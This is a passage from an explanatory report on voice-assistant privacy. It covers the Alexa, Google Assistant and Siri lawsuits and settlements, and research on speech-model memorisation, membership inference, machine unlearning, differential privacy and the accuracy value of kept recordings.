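The court counted Amazon's accurate terms in the company's favour even if customers hadn't read them, but where the terms may have been misleading, the plaintiffs lost because they hadn't read them. The results differ because deception depends on what a reasonable consumer would understand from the available information, while causation depends on what happened to the people suing. In practice, a company that makes a false promise in a document almost nobody reads faces little risk from this kind of lawsuit.

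To do better, a plaintiff would have to show that they relied on the promise, deleted a recording and later learned that the transcript had survived. Few customers could learn this without seeing Amazon's databases. The FTC didn't need to find such a person, because keeping the data for too long or ignoring a parent's request is alone enough to violate the children's privacy rule. Enforcement by a regulator is therefore probably more effective against broken deletion promises than a private lawsuit for deception.

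The ruling also affects training. The court accepted that Amazon had told customers it would use their recordings to improve its services, and it didn't limit "services" to Alexa. A registrant who accepted those terms therefore had no deception claim if Amazon used their voice to develop something other than Alexa.

In April 2026 the registrants asked the court to revive their claim, arguing that the court had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations. Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360. The court does not appear to have ruled on it.

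### Private talk near someone else's speaker

People who hadn't registered a device did better than those who had. Registrants had lost their wiretap claims in 2022 because the judge found that they had consented to the recording, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reports. Kaeli Garner, after whom the case is named, turned out to have registered a device too and later lost a wiretap claim for the same reason.

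By March 2026, four non-registrants remained, and Amazon argued that they had also consented. The court agreed about one, Michael McNealy, deciding that his wife had accepted Amazon's terms for both of them. He had bought an Alexa device with her, let her use his name for anything to do with electronics, and asked her to set up particular functions.

Lorlie Tesoriero's case was different because her husband had bought and set up the device. She had said that she left technical things to him, but the court found that this didn't necessarily make him her agent. Amazon also relied on a clause in its terms meant to bind everyone who uses Alexa under the customer's account. The court rejected this argument too, since using an appliance that someone else bought doesn't mean accepting the contract they signed.

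Amazon's best argument relied on a 2002 Washington Supreme Court ruling that people who send an email consent to its recording, because email can't work otherwise. Judge Lasnik accepted the comparison for requests to Alexa, which also have to be recorded for the device to respond. But when a false wake captures two people talking in their kitchen, neither of them is using the device, and the court wrote that their conversation "involved no technology whatsoever".

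This distinction fits how people think about these devices. They expect Alexa to listen when they ask it for the weather, but not when they tell a spouse about a medical test. The distinction also means a company can't get a bystander's consent just by publishing a privacy policy.

The court limited Tesoriero's claim to recordings from before the lawsuit. It treated her as having consented to later recordings, because she knew about false wakes by the time she sued and kept living with the device and using it. The rule is reasonable for a guest who knows about the problem and can ask the host to mute the speaker. It is much harsher for someone whose spouse wants to keep the device, because avoiding it completely might mean moving out. Oddly, the rule also means a company could weaken bystanders' claims by telling them more about false wakes.

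Even the surviving claims may be hard to win. Amazon argued that many recordings from false wakes contain only a few unintelligible words, and the court agreed that such recordings may not count as conversations under Washington law, so someone would have to go through Tesoriero's recordings one by one. Under federal law, a jury or judge will decide whether Amazon intended the recordings, given that it sold the devices knowing that some would wake by mistake. The state claims of Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland survived mainly because Amazon hadn't analysed those states' laws separately, so the order is weak evidence of how courts there would rule.

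Only Tesoriero, Babani and Watkins can now pursue these claims, and only for themselves. In July 2025 the judge refused to let non-registrants sue as a class. Amazon's potential liability is therefore much smaller, even though its devices have presumably recorded many people in the same position. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that the non-registrants had offered no way to determine how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Bystanders face a similar obstacle when they ask for deletion, because Amazon organises its records by account rather than by speaker.

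### What the Google and Apple settlements left undecided

The case against Google began in July 2019, two weeks after VRT reported on the contractors who listened to Google's recordings. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who hadn't said the wake word, and that Google used the recordings to improve its speech recognition and sent some to outside reviewers. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that they also accused Google of using private conversations to target adverts. Google denied wrongdoing.

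Google and the plaintiffs agreed to settle for $68 million, and the judge approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, after a hearing on 1 October. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. The lawyers get about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, and each of the four named plaintiffs gets $5,000. As of 19 October, the court still had to enter a final judgment before anyone could be paid.

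After those deductions and the estimated $1.7 million cost of running the settlement, about $42.6 million would remain, or roughly $29 per claim. PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for 68 million voice assistant privacy settlement* (2026) reports an estimate that 266 million people were eligible because of a false wake or outside review, so fewer than 1% filed claims and most will get nothing. Anyone who neither claimed nor opted out still gave up the right to sue Google over the same conduct.

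The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) doesn't require Google to delete anything. Google's only obligation is to pay, so someone who wanted their conversation erased would get a few dollars instead. Google explicitly doesn't agree to change its future conduct. It can therefore keep any recordings it still holds from false wakes, and any models it trained on them, unless another law or promise prevents it.

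The settlement also gives more to people who bought devices than to people whom the devices recorded. A buyer gets four points for each Google-made device, to a maximum of 12, even if it never woke by mistake. Someone recorded through a false wake gets one point. The difference reflects the strength of their legal positions. The court had earlier allowed buyers to sue as a class for breach of contract but had refused to certify classes for people whom Google had recorded by mistake or whose recordings it had shared with reviewers. Household members can claim the single point, but the settlement doesn't cover guests who lived elsewhere and had no Google Assistant of their own.

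The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the court hadn't decided in favour of either side. Google had already asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the buyers couldn't prove most elements of their claims, but the parties settled before the judge ruled. A trial might have established how often Google's devices woke by mistake and what the company did with the recordings.

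The size of a settlement is a poor guide to whether the accusations are true. The plaintiffs' lawyers said Google's $68 million settlement was between 15% and 57% of the damages they could have recovered, which implies total damages of about $120 million to $450 million. Google disputed those estimates. A company may also settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of more internal documents.

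Apple reached a similar settlement over Siri for $95 million in December 2024, according to PYMNTS. It covered claims that Siri had recorded private conversations without consent between September 2014 and December 2024. Apple paid more than Google, but the two cases involved different devices, periods and legal claims, so the amounts don't show which assistant recorded more conversations by mistake.

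The public has learned much more from the Garner case than from the settlements. The laboratory teams could count how often a speaker's light came on, but only Amazon's records could show its own estimate of the rate across millions of homes and how it described false wakes internally. Such documents can also help the company, as when Amazon showed that no one had reviewed the plaintiffs' false wakes. But the public usually sees only what a judge quotes, so if a case settles early, the most informative documents may remain private.

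### Illinois claims over voiceprints and models

Amazon's largest liability may come from Wilcosky v. Amazon, the Illinois case about Alexa's Voice ID. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon created voiceprints without the written notice and consent that state law requires. Amazon denies the allegation. In November 2025 a federal judge certified a class of about 1.2 million people whose voiceprints were created since June 2014. At the statutory minimum of $1,000 per person, damages would be $1.2 billion, 48 times the penalty in the FTC's case. At $5,000 per person, they would be $6 billion.

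In March 2026 an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class certification, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). Certifying the class doesn't mean that Amazon broke the law. A first mediation had failed in February, and the parties scheduled a second for 29 October.

The non-registrants in Garner couldn't sue as a class partly because nobody could count the recordings of each person. A voiceprint belongs to a particular speaker, so Amazon's records should make it much easier to work out who is in the Wilcosky class. Companies therefore face greater legal risk when they recognise a speaker than when they record someone without identifying them. This discourages them from making voiceprints, but also from building tools that would let bystanders find their own recordings.

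In Rogers v. Amazon, a newer Illinois lawsuit filed in May 2026, six broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators allege that Amazon extracted voiceprints from their professional recordings to train the models behind Alexa+ and its other synthetic voices. They want the court to order Amazon to destroy those voiceprints and to destroy or retrain the models, an order that none of the other plaintiffs discussed here obtained. Although the case concerns professional recordings, a ruling on the models could also matter to people whose household recordings a company has used for training.

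The plaintiffs first have to show that Amazon used their voices. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) cites Amazon's descriptions of its training data, including 100,000 hours of public-domain speech for one model, and notes that the plaintiffs' work is publicly available. This makes the allegation plausible but doesn't prove that any particular narrator is in the data. The plaintiffs also want Amazon to identify the sources of its training recordings, which outsiders usually can't determine by listening to a model's output.

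They then have to show that the models still contain something of theirs. Their lawyers argue that a speaker's characteristics are "encoded in the model parameters themselves", so a company can't remove them by deleting a file. If the lawyers are right, erasing the original recordings would leave the most commercially valuable copy untouched. Amazon could answer that a model trained on many thousands of speakers learns how people talk in general and retains little of any one person. The answer may depend on whether a model imitates voices or only transcribes them, and the court would need technical evidence about the specific models.

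## Experiments on removing speech from trained models

Suppose the company agrees to the dinner guest's request and erases the clip about diabetes from all its servers. A model trained on the clip still has weights that the clip helped to set. Whether this matters depends on how much anyone could recover from the model. Researchers have tested this on speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and speech synthesisers, which turn text into speech.

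### What speech models memorise

A good recogniser transcribes most clear sentences correctly whether or not it trained on them, so a correct transcript isn't evidence of memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure for neural networks that gets around this. Researchers plant an artificial example $c$ in the training data, then rank it among a set $R$ of similar examples that they left out, according to how well the model handles each one:

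$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(c)$$

An example that the model hasn't memorised should rank near the middle on average, which gives an exposure of about 1. An example ranked first among 20,000 has an exposure of about 14.3.

Wang, Thakkar and Mathews at Google tested memorisation in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) by adding nonsense sentences to the training data, spoken by synthetic voices at four times normal speed. Their recognisers couldn't transcribe such fast speech without having trained on it. They measured each clip's exposure, which is based on how it ranks against similar clips left out of training. When a clip occurred 16 times in the training set, its exposure in the larger model was almost always the maximum. A follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024), found an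 average exposure of 4.8 for clips that occurred only once, which corresponds to ranking in the top 4%. These clips were deliberately strange, and an ordinary request for a timer is probably memorised much less.

Recovering content is harder than detecting memorisation. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) took about 1,000 audiobook sentences that contained names, covered the names with noise and checked whether a speech recogniser still transcribed them. It produced the right name for about 1.5% of the sentences, even though its underlying model had trained only on the audio, without transcripts. A 2022 study had recovered the right name 11.8% of the time from a recogniser trained on transcripts. The right name never appeared for sentences outside the training data.

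In the 2024 test, the recogniser produced a name for 11% to 14% of the training sentences, and most of those names were wrong. If it produced a name for the dinner guest's remark, it would be more likely to attribute the diabetes to someone else than to the guest. Removing sentences with names before training cut the success rate to between 0 and 0.3%, but a company can do this only if it knows in advance what is sensitive.

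Newer assistants answer questions as well as transcribing them, so they can leak facts more directly. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, a study from Meta, Liu (2026) trained an open model on 2,000 spoken questions about invented people, half of them about private details such as phone numbers and salaries. After five passes through the data, the model revealed 1.3% of the private answers. After 40 passes it revealed 49.4%, even when the questions were asked in synthetic voices it hadn't trained on.

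The 49.4% figure is close to a worst case, since companies often train large audio models on each example only once. The risk is therefore much lower for a remark that a smart speaker overheard once. But people repeat some things to their devices, such as a relative's name or a home address.

### Telling whether a clip was in the training data

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to tell whether it was trained on a particular clip or person's speech. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random training clip above a random clip from outside the training data, so guessing scores 50%. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) summarises earlier studies that reported high accuracy on several kinds of speech model.

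Some of that success may have been an illusion. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two open models with published training data. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, membership inference scored 93.8% on one model. But a simple classifier with no access to the model scored 99.8%, because the training and test recordings sound different. On SPGISpeech, a speech collection without such differences, membership inference scored only 51.9% on one model and 50.7% on the other.

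Training data seems much easier to detect in synthesisers. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three synthesisers on 3,000 to 5,000 clips, then tested whether they could identify what was in the training data. Their test for whether a person's speech had been included used three clips of that person and reached an AUC between 84% and nearly 100%. For individual recordings, the AUC was 80% to 90%. Dong and colleagues' objection applies less here because the comparison clips came from the same collections as the training clips, and the test for individual recordings still worked when every comparison clip came from someone in the training data.

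The two results are compatible. Cai and colleagues' synthesisers were each fine-tuned on recordings of fewer than 50 people to reproduce voices, while Dong and colleagues' models were trained on far more material and produce text. A single kitchen recording used to train a large recogniser is more like the case Dong and colleagues studied. The narrators suing in Rogers v. Amazon are closer to the speakers in Cai and colleagues' study, although Amazon's model, trained on 100,000 hours of speech, may retain much less of each speaker than a synthesiser tuned on a few thousand clips.

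### Retraining without the deleted speech

The most reliable remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the remaining data. When Liu did this, the share of private answers the model revealed fell from 49.4% to 0.7%, and its accuracy on harmless questions about the same people rose from 65.3% to 70.4%.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. A company that regularly releases new versions could instead leave deleted recordings out of the training data for the next one, at almost no extra cost. Until then, the recordings would still influence the old version.

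A speech synthesiser can still imitate someone after being retrained without any of their recordings. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained a voice-cloning model without ten of its speakers. When they gave it samples of those speakers' voices, the average similarity of the clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The model had learned to copy any voice from a few seconds of audio, including voices it had never trained on. Retraining therefore removes a person's data from the model but gives them almost no protection against being cloned.

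### Retraining one shard at a time

Sharding reduces the computation needed for retraining. The company splits the training data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. A deletion request then affects only the model whose shard held the data. In the standard method, SISA, the company also saves each model at stages during training, so it can restart from the last version saved before the model used the deleted data. *MobText-SISA* explains this process for records of people's journeys.

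If requests fall on shards at random, a given shard avoids one request with probability $1 - 1/S$ and avoids all of $k$ requests with probability $(1 - 1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

| Requests in a batch | Retrained out of 20 shards | Retrained out of 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 10.0 (1%) |
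| 50 | 18.5 (92%) | 48.8 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 20 (100%) | 632 (63%) |

With 20 shards, a batch of 50 requests removes most of the saving. Handling them one at a time would be worse, since the company would retrain a shard 50 times, the equivalent of two and a half full retrainings. More shards help, but not at the scale of a popular assistant. If 100 million people owned a device and one in 10,000 of them sent a request in the same month, the 10,000 requests would almost certainly affect every shard, even with 1,000 of them.

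The calculation also holds only if each request affects a single shard. If the company assigned recordings to shards at random, a customer with 240 recordings in the training set would almost certainly have some in all 20 shards, and one request would mean retraining everything. Grouping recordings by account avoids this, but the company then has to keep the link between training data and accounts, which Google and others remove to protect privacy. A guest recorded in several homes would still have recordings in several shards.

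Small shards can also make models less accurate. *SAFE Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports image tests in which SISA's accuracy with 256 shards was up to 14.3% lower than a rival method's. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025) applied sharding to models that detect emotion and depression from speech. Averaging the weights of the separate models into one preserved more accuracy after deletion than SISA did.

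### Approximate unlearning in speech recognisers

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining any of it. Most methods look for new weights $\theta'$ that minimise two terms together:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(D_f) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(D_r)$$

The first term is low when the model no longer shows the influence of the deleted data $D_f$, and the second is low when the model still performs well on the remaining data $D_r$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to increase the error on the deleted examples.

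*Speech Unlearning* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) tested five unlearning methods on keyword-recognition models. Before unlearning, average accuracy on test clips was 96.1%. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the deleted clips to 12.3%, but it also reduced test accuracy to 7.1%, leaving the models almost useless. Training on random labels for the deleted clips kept test accuracy at 90.4%, but the models still recognised 95.1% of the deleted clips.

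The paper counts the second result as a failure to forget. That seems too harsh, because a model that had never trained on a particular clip of a common word would probably recognise it anyway. The right comparison is with a model retrained without the clip. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) has a similar problem, since it treats a recogniser as having forgotten a person when the recogniser can't transcribe their speech. Some people may want that, but most customers who delete old recordings presumably still want to use voice commands. A recogniser that failed only for them would also reveal that they had asked for deletion.

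*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the better comparison, between a speech recogniser trained on 100 people reading English sentences and one that never trained on the five people the study tried to remove. In the early layers, membership inference succeeded even on the second model, because those layers pick up natural differences between voices. At the sixth layer, its accuracy fell to 52% on that model but was still 75% on the original, and the gap reflects what the original had learned about the five in training. The researchers therefore worked on that layer, where clips from the same person form a cluster. Their method pushes each deleted speaker's clips away from the centre of their cluster while the model continues training on everyone else's transcripts.

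| | Before | After unlearning | Retrained without the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors, deleted speakers | 8.90% | 9.55% | 11.05% |
| Word errors, remaining speakers | 7.75% | 7.60% | 7.43% |
| Word errors, new speakers | 7.69% | 7.30% | 7.06% |
| Membership score, deleted speakers | 60.1% | 52.6% | 52.7% |
| Membership score, remaining speakers | 70.4% | 74.8% | 69.8% |

For the deleted speakers, the membership score almost exactly matched the retrained model's, and the recogniser lost very little accuracy. These are the most encouraging results so far for recognisers. But as a side effect, the other 95 people became somewhat easier to identify as part of the training data (last row). The experiment also used clean recordings and only one kind of membership test, so a different test might still find traces of the five deleted speakers.

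Facts may be harder to remove than voices. Liu used gradient ascent to reduce the share of private answers the model revealed from 49.4% to 9.7%, and accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 65.3% to 62.1%. Reducing the share to 1.0% lowered that accuracy to 37.0%. The model seems to store someone's salary and their favourite hobby in much the same way, so removing one damages the other. Liu also trained the model to refuse private questions, but this only discourages it from answering and may leave the facts in its weights.

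Tests on text models suggest that such facts can survive unlearning. *ShadowBench* (2026) questioned models indirectly after unlearning. A model that reasons before answering became less accurate when asked directly, but largely kept related associations. In a model that doesn't reason first, the associations disappeared only when the model was severely damaged. A company that checked its model by asking directly about the guest's diabetes could therefore miss the associations that remained.

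The company also has to decide what to remove. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) examines requests to remove something, such as a song, from a text model when nobody has a list of the relevant training examples. When software searched for the examples, the results varied greatly between models and methods, and none removed only the intended material. A company with good records wouldn't have this problem with a single recording, but it might if a guest's remark also appeared in summaries and corrected transcripts.

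Approximate unlearning usually requires a copy of the data being removed. Ok and colleagues' method, for example, repeatedly runs the deleted speakers' clips through the model. A company that plans to unlearn a recording this way therefore can't erase it promptly. Retraining requires only a list of what to leave out.

### Blocking a voice in a synthesiser

Since retraining barely affects voice cloning, Kim and colleagues trained their model to produce a random voice when given a deleted speaker's voice. Similarity to the ten deleted speakers fell to 0.169, about the same as between two different people. Similarity for other voices fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and word errors rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. The method also worked on a person who was never in the training data.

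In effect, this blocks output, which is useful for someone who fears fraud. But it applies to only one company's model, and a thief could use another. The researchers also point out that it may prevent people with similar voices from using the synthesiser.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a way to block voices while a speech synthesiser runs, without retraining it. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a comparable method for speech recognisers, which hides only the words of people who have opted out. Unlike deletion, this method could protect bystanders in future conversations. However, it needs a voice sample from everyone who opts out, including the people most worried about voiceprints.

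### Model deletion orders

A model deletion order avoids the technical problem of separating one person's data from the rest. The company identifies all models that used the unlawfully held data, withdraws them from service and erases their weights, including backups and the partial versions saved during training. It can then train a replacement on data it may lawfully use.

The order also has to cover models built from the original. Companies often train a small model to imitate a large one, or use one model to label data for the next. If a company erases only the original, some of what it learned may survive in the others. An order can't remove copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

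An order makes the most sense when unlawful recordings are a large part of the training data, or when the company can't say which recordings it used. In the second case, it also gives companies a good reason to keep proper records.

### Limiting what a model learns in the first place

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, so that little remains to be deleted later. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible models $E$,

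$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less difference it makes whether the person took part. To limit this difference, engineers cap ("clip") each person's influence on every update to the weights and then add random noise.

The inequality also limits membership inference. If a test wrongly flags 1% of outside clips, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ it can correctly flag at most $e \times 1\%$, or about 2.7%, of training clips. At the same error rate, a test correctly flagged 28% of training clips on one of Cai and colleagues' synthesisers, which had no such protection. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains this test. A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore tells customers very little unless the company also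 publishes $\varepsilon$.

The protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a person or a recording. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per recording adds up to 24 for someone with 240 recordings, which is effectively no protection. If the guarantee covers each account, it protects a guest recorded in one home as well as the host.

Capping each example's influence and adding noise makes a recogniser less accurate. Wang and colleagues considered the loss unacceptable for large recognisers, so they kept the cap and left out the noise. This almost eliminated the memorisation they had measured, but the word error rate rose from 4.44% to 4.95% in their smaller model, and training slowed by 30%. Capping the average influence of small groups of examples instead had almost no effect on accuracy or training speed, but it protected frequently repeated clips less well. Neither version has a mathematical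 guarantee of privacy, because both leave out the noise.

Federated learning keeps the recordings on people's devices. The company sends out a model, each device trains it on local audio and returns only the changes to the weights, and the company averages these and sends out the improved version. No employee can listen to the recordings, and there is no central store for a thief to copy. However, this training may improve speech recognisers only modestly. *Federated Learning in ASR* (Yu, Freiwald and colleagues, 2021) found only small improvements in two kinds of recogniser.

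The model changes that devices send back in federated learning can also reveal personal information. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) examines how to infer personal traits from these changes without any of the person's audio, and notes that earlier researchers had re-identified speakers. To reduce this risk, *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) combines federated learning with differential privacy. Federated learning alone doesn't make later deletion easier. The owner can erase the audio on their device, but the company has already averaged the resulting changes into its model and has no recording to use for approximate unlearning.

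### What an outsider could verify

Someone who asked a company to block their voice can partly check whether it did by giving its synthesiser a sample and listening for their voice in the result. Even if the result doesn't sound like them, the synthesiser might still imitate their voice from a different sample.

It is much harder to check whether a model was trained on a deleted recording. The test that Cai and colleagues used for individual recordings requires the exact recording, so a customer would have to save a copy before asking the company to erase it. A dinner guest recorded by the customer's device would have no copy. The test for whether a model was trained on any of a person's speech requires only a few clips of that person, but it can't show which recordings the company used or whether it obtained them lawfully.

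An auditor could run a better test by opening test accounts, recording similar sentences on each, and deleting half the recordings before the company trains its next model. If the model then responded to the deleted recordings as it did to the remaining ones, but differently to similar clips the company never received, the company probably trained on the deleted recordings. Because the three groups would sound alike, the result wouldn't have the flaw that Dong and colleagues found in tests on LibriSpeech.

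Such an audit would detect a general failure more easily than an occasional one. Suppose the auditor's test flags 28% of training clips and 1% of others. If the company ignored every deletion request, the test would flag 28% of the deleted clips instead of 1%, and the failure would be obvious. If the company missed one request in 1,000, then among 100,000 deleted clips the test would flag about 28 correctly and 999 wrongly. On a large recogniser, where membership inference is barely more accurate than guessing, even a general failure might go unnoticed.

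Finding no trace of the clip in the model's behaviour doesn't prove that the company kept its promise, because the clip may have been in the training data without any detectable effect. Such training would matter little for the guest's privacy, but it would still break a rule against using the data at all, like the training clause in Amazon's 2023 order. Outsiders can't confirm compliance with that clause by questioning Alexa.

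Users who request deletion have to take the company's word for which recordings it used, whether it retrained the right shards, what value of $\varepsilon$ it achieved and whether it erased old copies of the weights. A regulator with access to the training records could check most of this. It would also need to confirm that customers are using the model described in those records, since a company could retrain a model correctly and leave the old one running.

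## Evidence on the value of kept recordings and the case for deletion

Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company has removed a recording from a model, so the surest protection is for the company never to train on it. Without such recordings, smart speakers may recognize speech less accurately. Amazon kept children's recordings partly to improve recognition.

### What recordings from homes add

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number the person said. Current systems do very well on clear speech close to a microphone, so a company gains little from recording more of it, but speech from across a room is much harder to recognise.

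For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber and calculated how their sentences would sound in 14 furnished rooms, from an average of about four metres away. The mean error of 15 leading speech recognisers was 4.4% on the original recordings, 10.1% in the quietest rooms and 41.3% in the noisiest. Most of the speakers weren't native English speakers, but the same people spoke in every condition, so their accents don't explain the increase.

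A speech recogniser should work better in kitchens if it has been trained on recordings made in kitchens. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) describes an assistant that ran on the device and, by its developers' choice, sent them no recordings. They still called data from real use "extremely valuable" and had to imitate it by adding noise and echo to clean speech.

Children and people with speech impairments have more to gain from kept recordings than most, because recognisers are trained mainly on typical adult speech. *KIRA* (2026) describes a reading test for young children. Its recogniser misidentified 41.7% of individual speech sounds at first and 23.0% after training on children's speech. For people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that affect control of the speech muscles, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites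 word error rates that often exceed 30% for moderate impairment and 60% for severe cases. Some of these people also find a keyboard difficult, so they need voice control more than customers whose speech it already recognises.

The best argument for keeping voice recordings is that the people whom assistants understand worst could benefit most from them, and hardly anyone other than the companies that sell listening devices has such recordings.

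### More hours or more kinds of speech

Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, measured how error falls as data grows. They trained OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda:

| Hours of Kinyarwanda | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.2% |
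| 1,000 | 7.7% |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours cut the error by 32 percentage points, and the last 400 hours cut it by half a point. From 50 hours up, error falls roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.17}$, where $N$ is the number of hours, so doubling the data removes about 11% of the remaining errors.

Large companies already have much more speech data, so more of the same may help them even less. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained recognisers on 11,000 to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Accuracy in Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving well before 180,000 hours, then improved a lot when the team added speech from a new source. The team concluded that more data without more variety soon stops helping.

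If the same holds for smart speakers, Amazon would learn little from another million timer requests and more from recordings of shouting, crying, several people talking at once, or someone whose speech has changed after a stroke. The recordings most useful for training would therefore often be the ones people most want to delete.

### Whose speech recognisers get wrong

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model overall, the rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. Whisper's large-v3 model had a smaller gap, at 10.3% and 9.4%, but made more errors for both groups.

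Some of these gaps may come from the test. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns that Fair-Speech has too few speakers in some subgroups, and that its high error for people aged 31 to 45 probably reflects poor balancing. But ethnic differences also appear in other tests. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) used commands recorded for the loudspeaker maker Sonos and found the highest error rates for Latino and Asian speakers, with no consistent difference between men and women.

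*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested companies' own speech recognisers as they were in 2022. Apple's made errors on 14% of words from White speakers and 24% from each of the Black, Chicano and Yakama groups. Amazon's made errors on 7% of words from White speakers and between 9% and 13% from the other groups. The exact numbers aren't reliable because the study had only 16 speakers, who read word lists.

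A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that keeping more recordings would close it. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests on Indian-accented English, Whisper's medium model had an error rate of 13.2%, while the larger large-v3 model's was 19.0%. About half of large-v3's errors were words that nobody had said, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The researchers think the part of a model that processes the audio matters more for fairness than the size of its language model.

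Household recordings are also hard to use for finding such gaps, because they aren't labeled with users' ethnicity. The company would have to ask users or guess from their voices. The usual test collections avoid this problem. According to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026), both Meta's Fair-Speech and the Sonos collection consist of smart-speaker commands from paid participants, with details such as age attached. The Sonos collection has 170,000 recordings.

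Companies can also make better use of the speech they already have. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025) had few recordings of children aged 4 to 7, so they used each one four times in training. They used each recording of children aged 11 to 15 twice. With no new recordings, error fell from 24.2% to 22.0% on spontaneous speech and from 16.4% to 14.0% on one collection of reading aloud.

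### An illustration of why it matters who deletes

The figures in this illustration are hypothetical and don't predict the effect on any product. Suppose a recogniser's error depends on the amount of training data as

$$E(N) = kN^{-0.2}$$

where $k$ is a constant. This is slightly steeper than the Kinyarwanda results, so it makes lost data look a little more costly. If customers delete a random 30% of the recordings, the error grows by a factor of $0.7^{-0.2} \approx 1.07$, or about 7%. A word error rate of 5% would become 5.4%, which few people would notice.

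Now suppose that one group supplies 5% of the recordings and deletes 90% of its share. The company loses only 4.5% of its data. But if the model learns nothing about this group from anyone else's speech, the group's error rate rises by about 58% ($0.1^{-0.2} \approx 1.58$), from 5% to 7.9%. If everyone started at 5%, the average error rate across all customers would rise by only 3%, less than half as much as after the random deletions, so a company that tracked only the average would miss most of the harm to this group.

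The 58% depends heavily on how much the model learns from other people. Let $c$ be the value of an hour of someone else's speech, compared with an hour from the group itself. The group's effective amount of data is then

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{own}} + c\,N_{\text{others}}$$

| Value of others' speech ($c$) | Rise in the group's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 8% |

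If other people's speech is worth even a tenth as much, the harm to the group is about the same as from the random deletions. The real value presumably varies, and may be high for a mild regional accent and low for severe dysarthria. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on one collection of children's speech had an error rate of 21.7% on a second collection, compared with 14.6% for one trained on the second collection itself. This suggests that even other children's speech isn't a full substitute, although the children in the two collections may also have been talking about different things.

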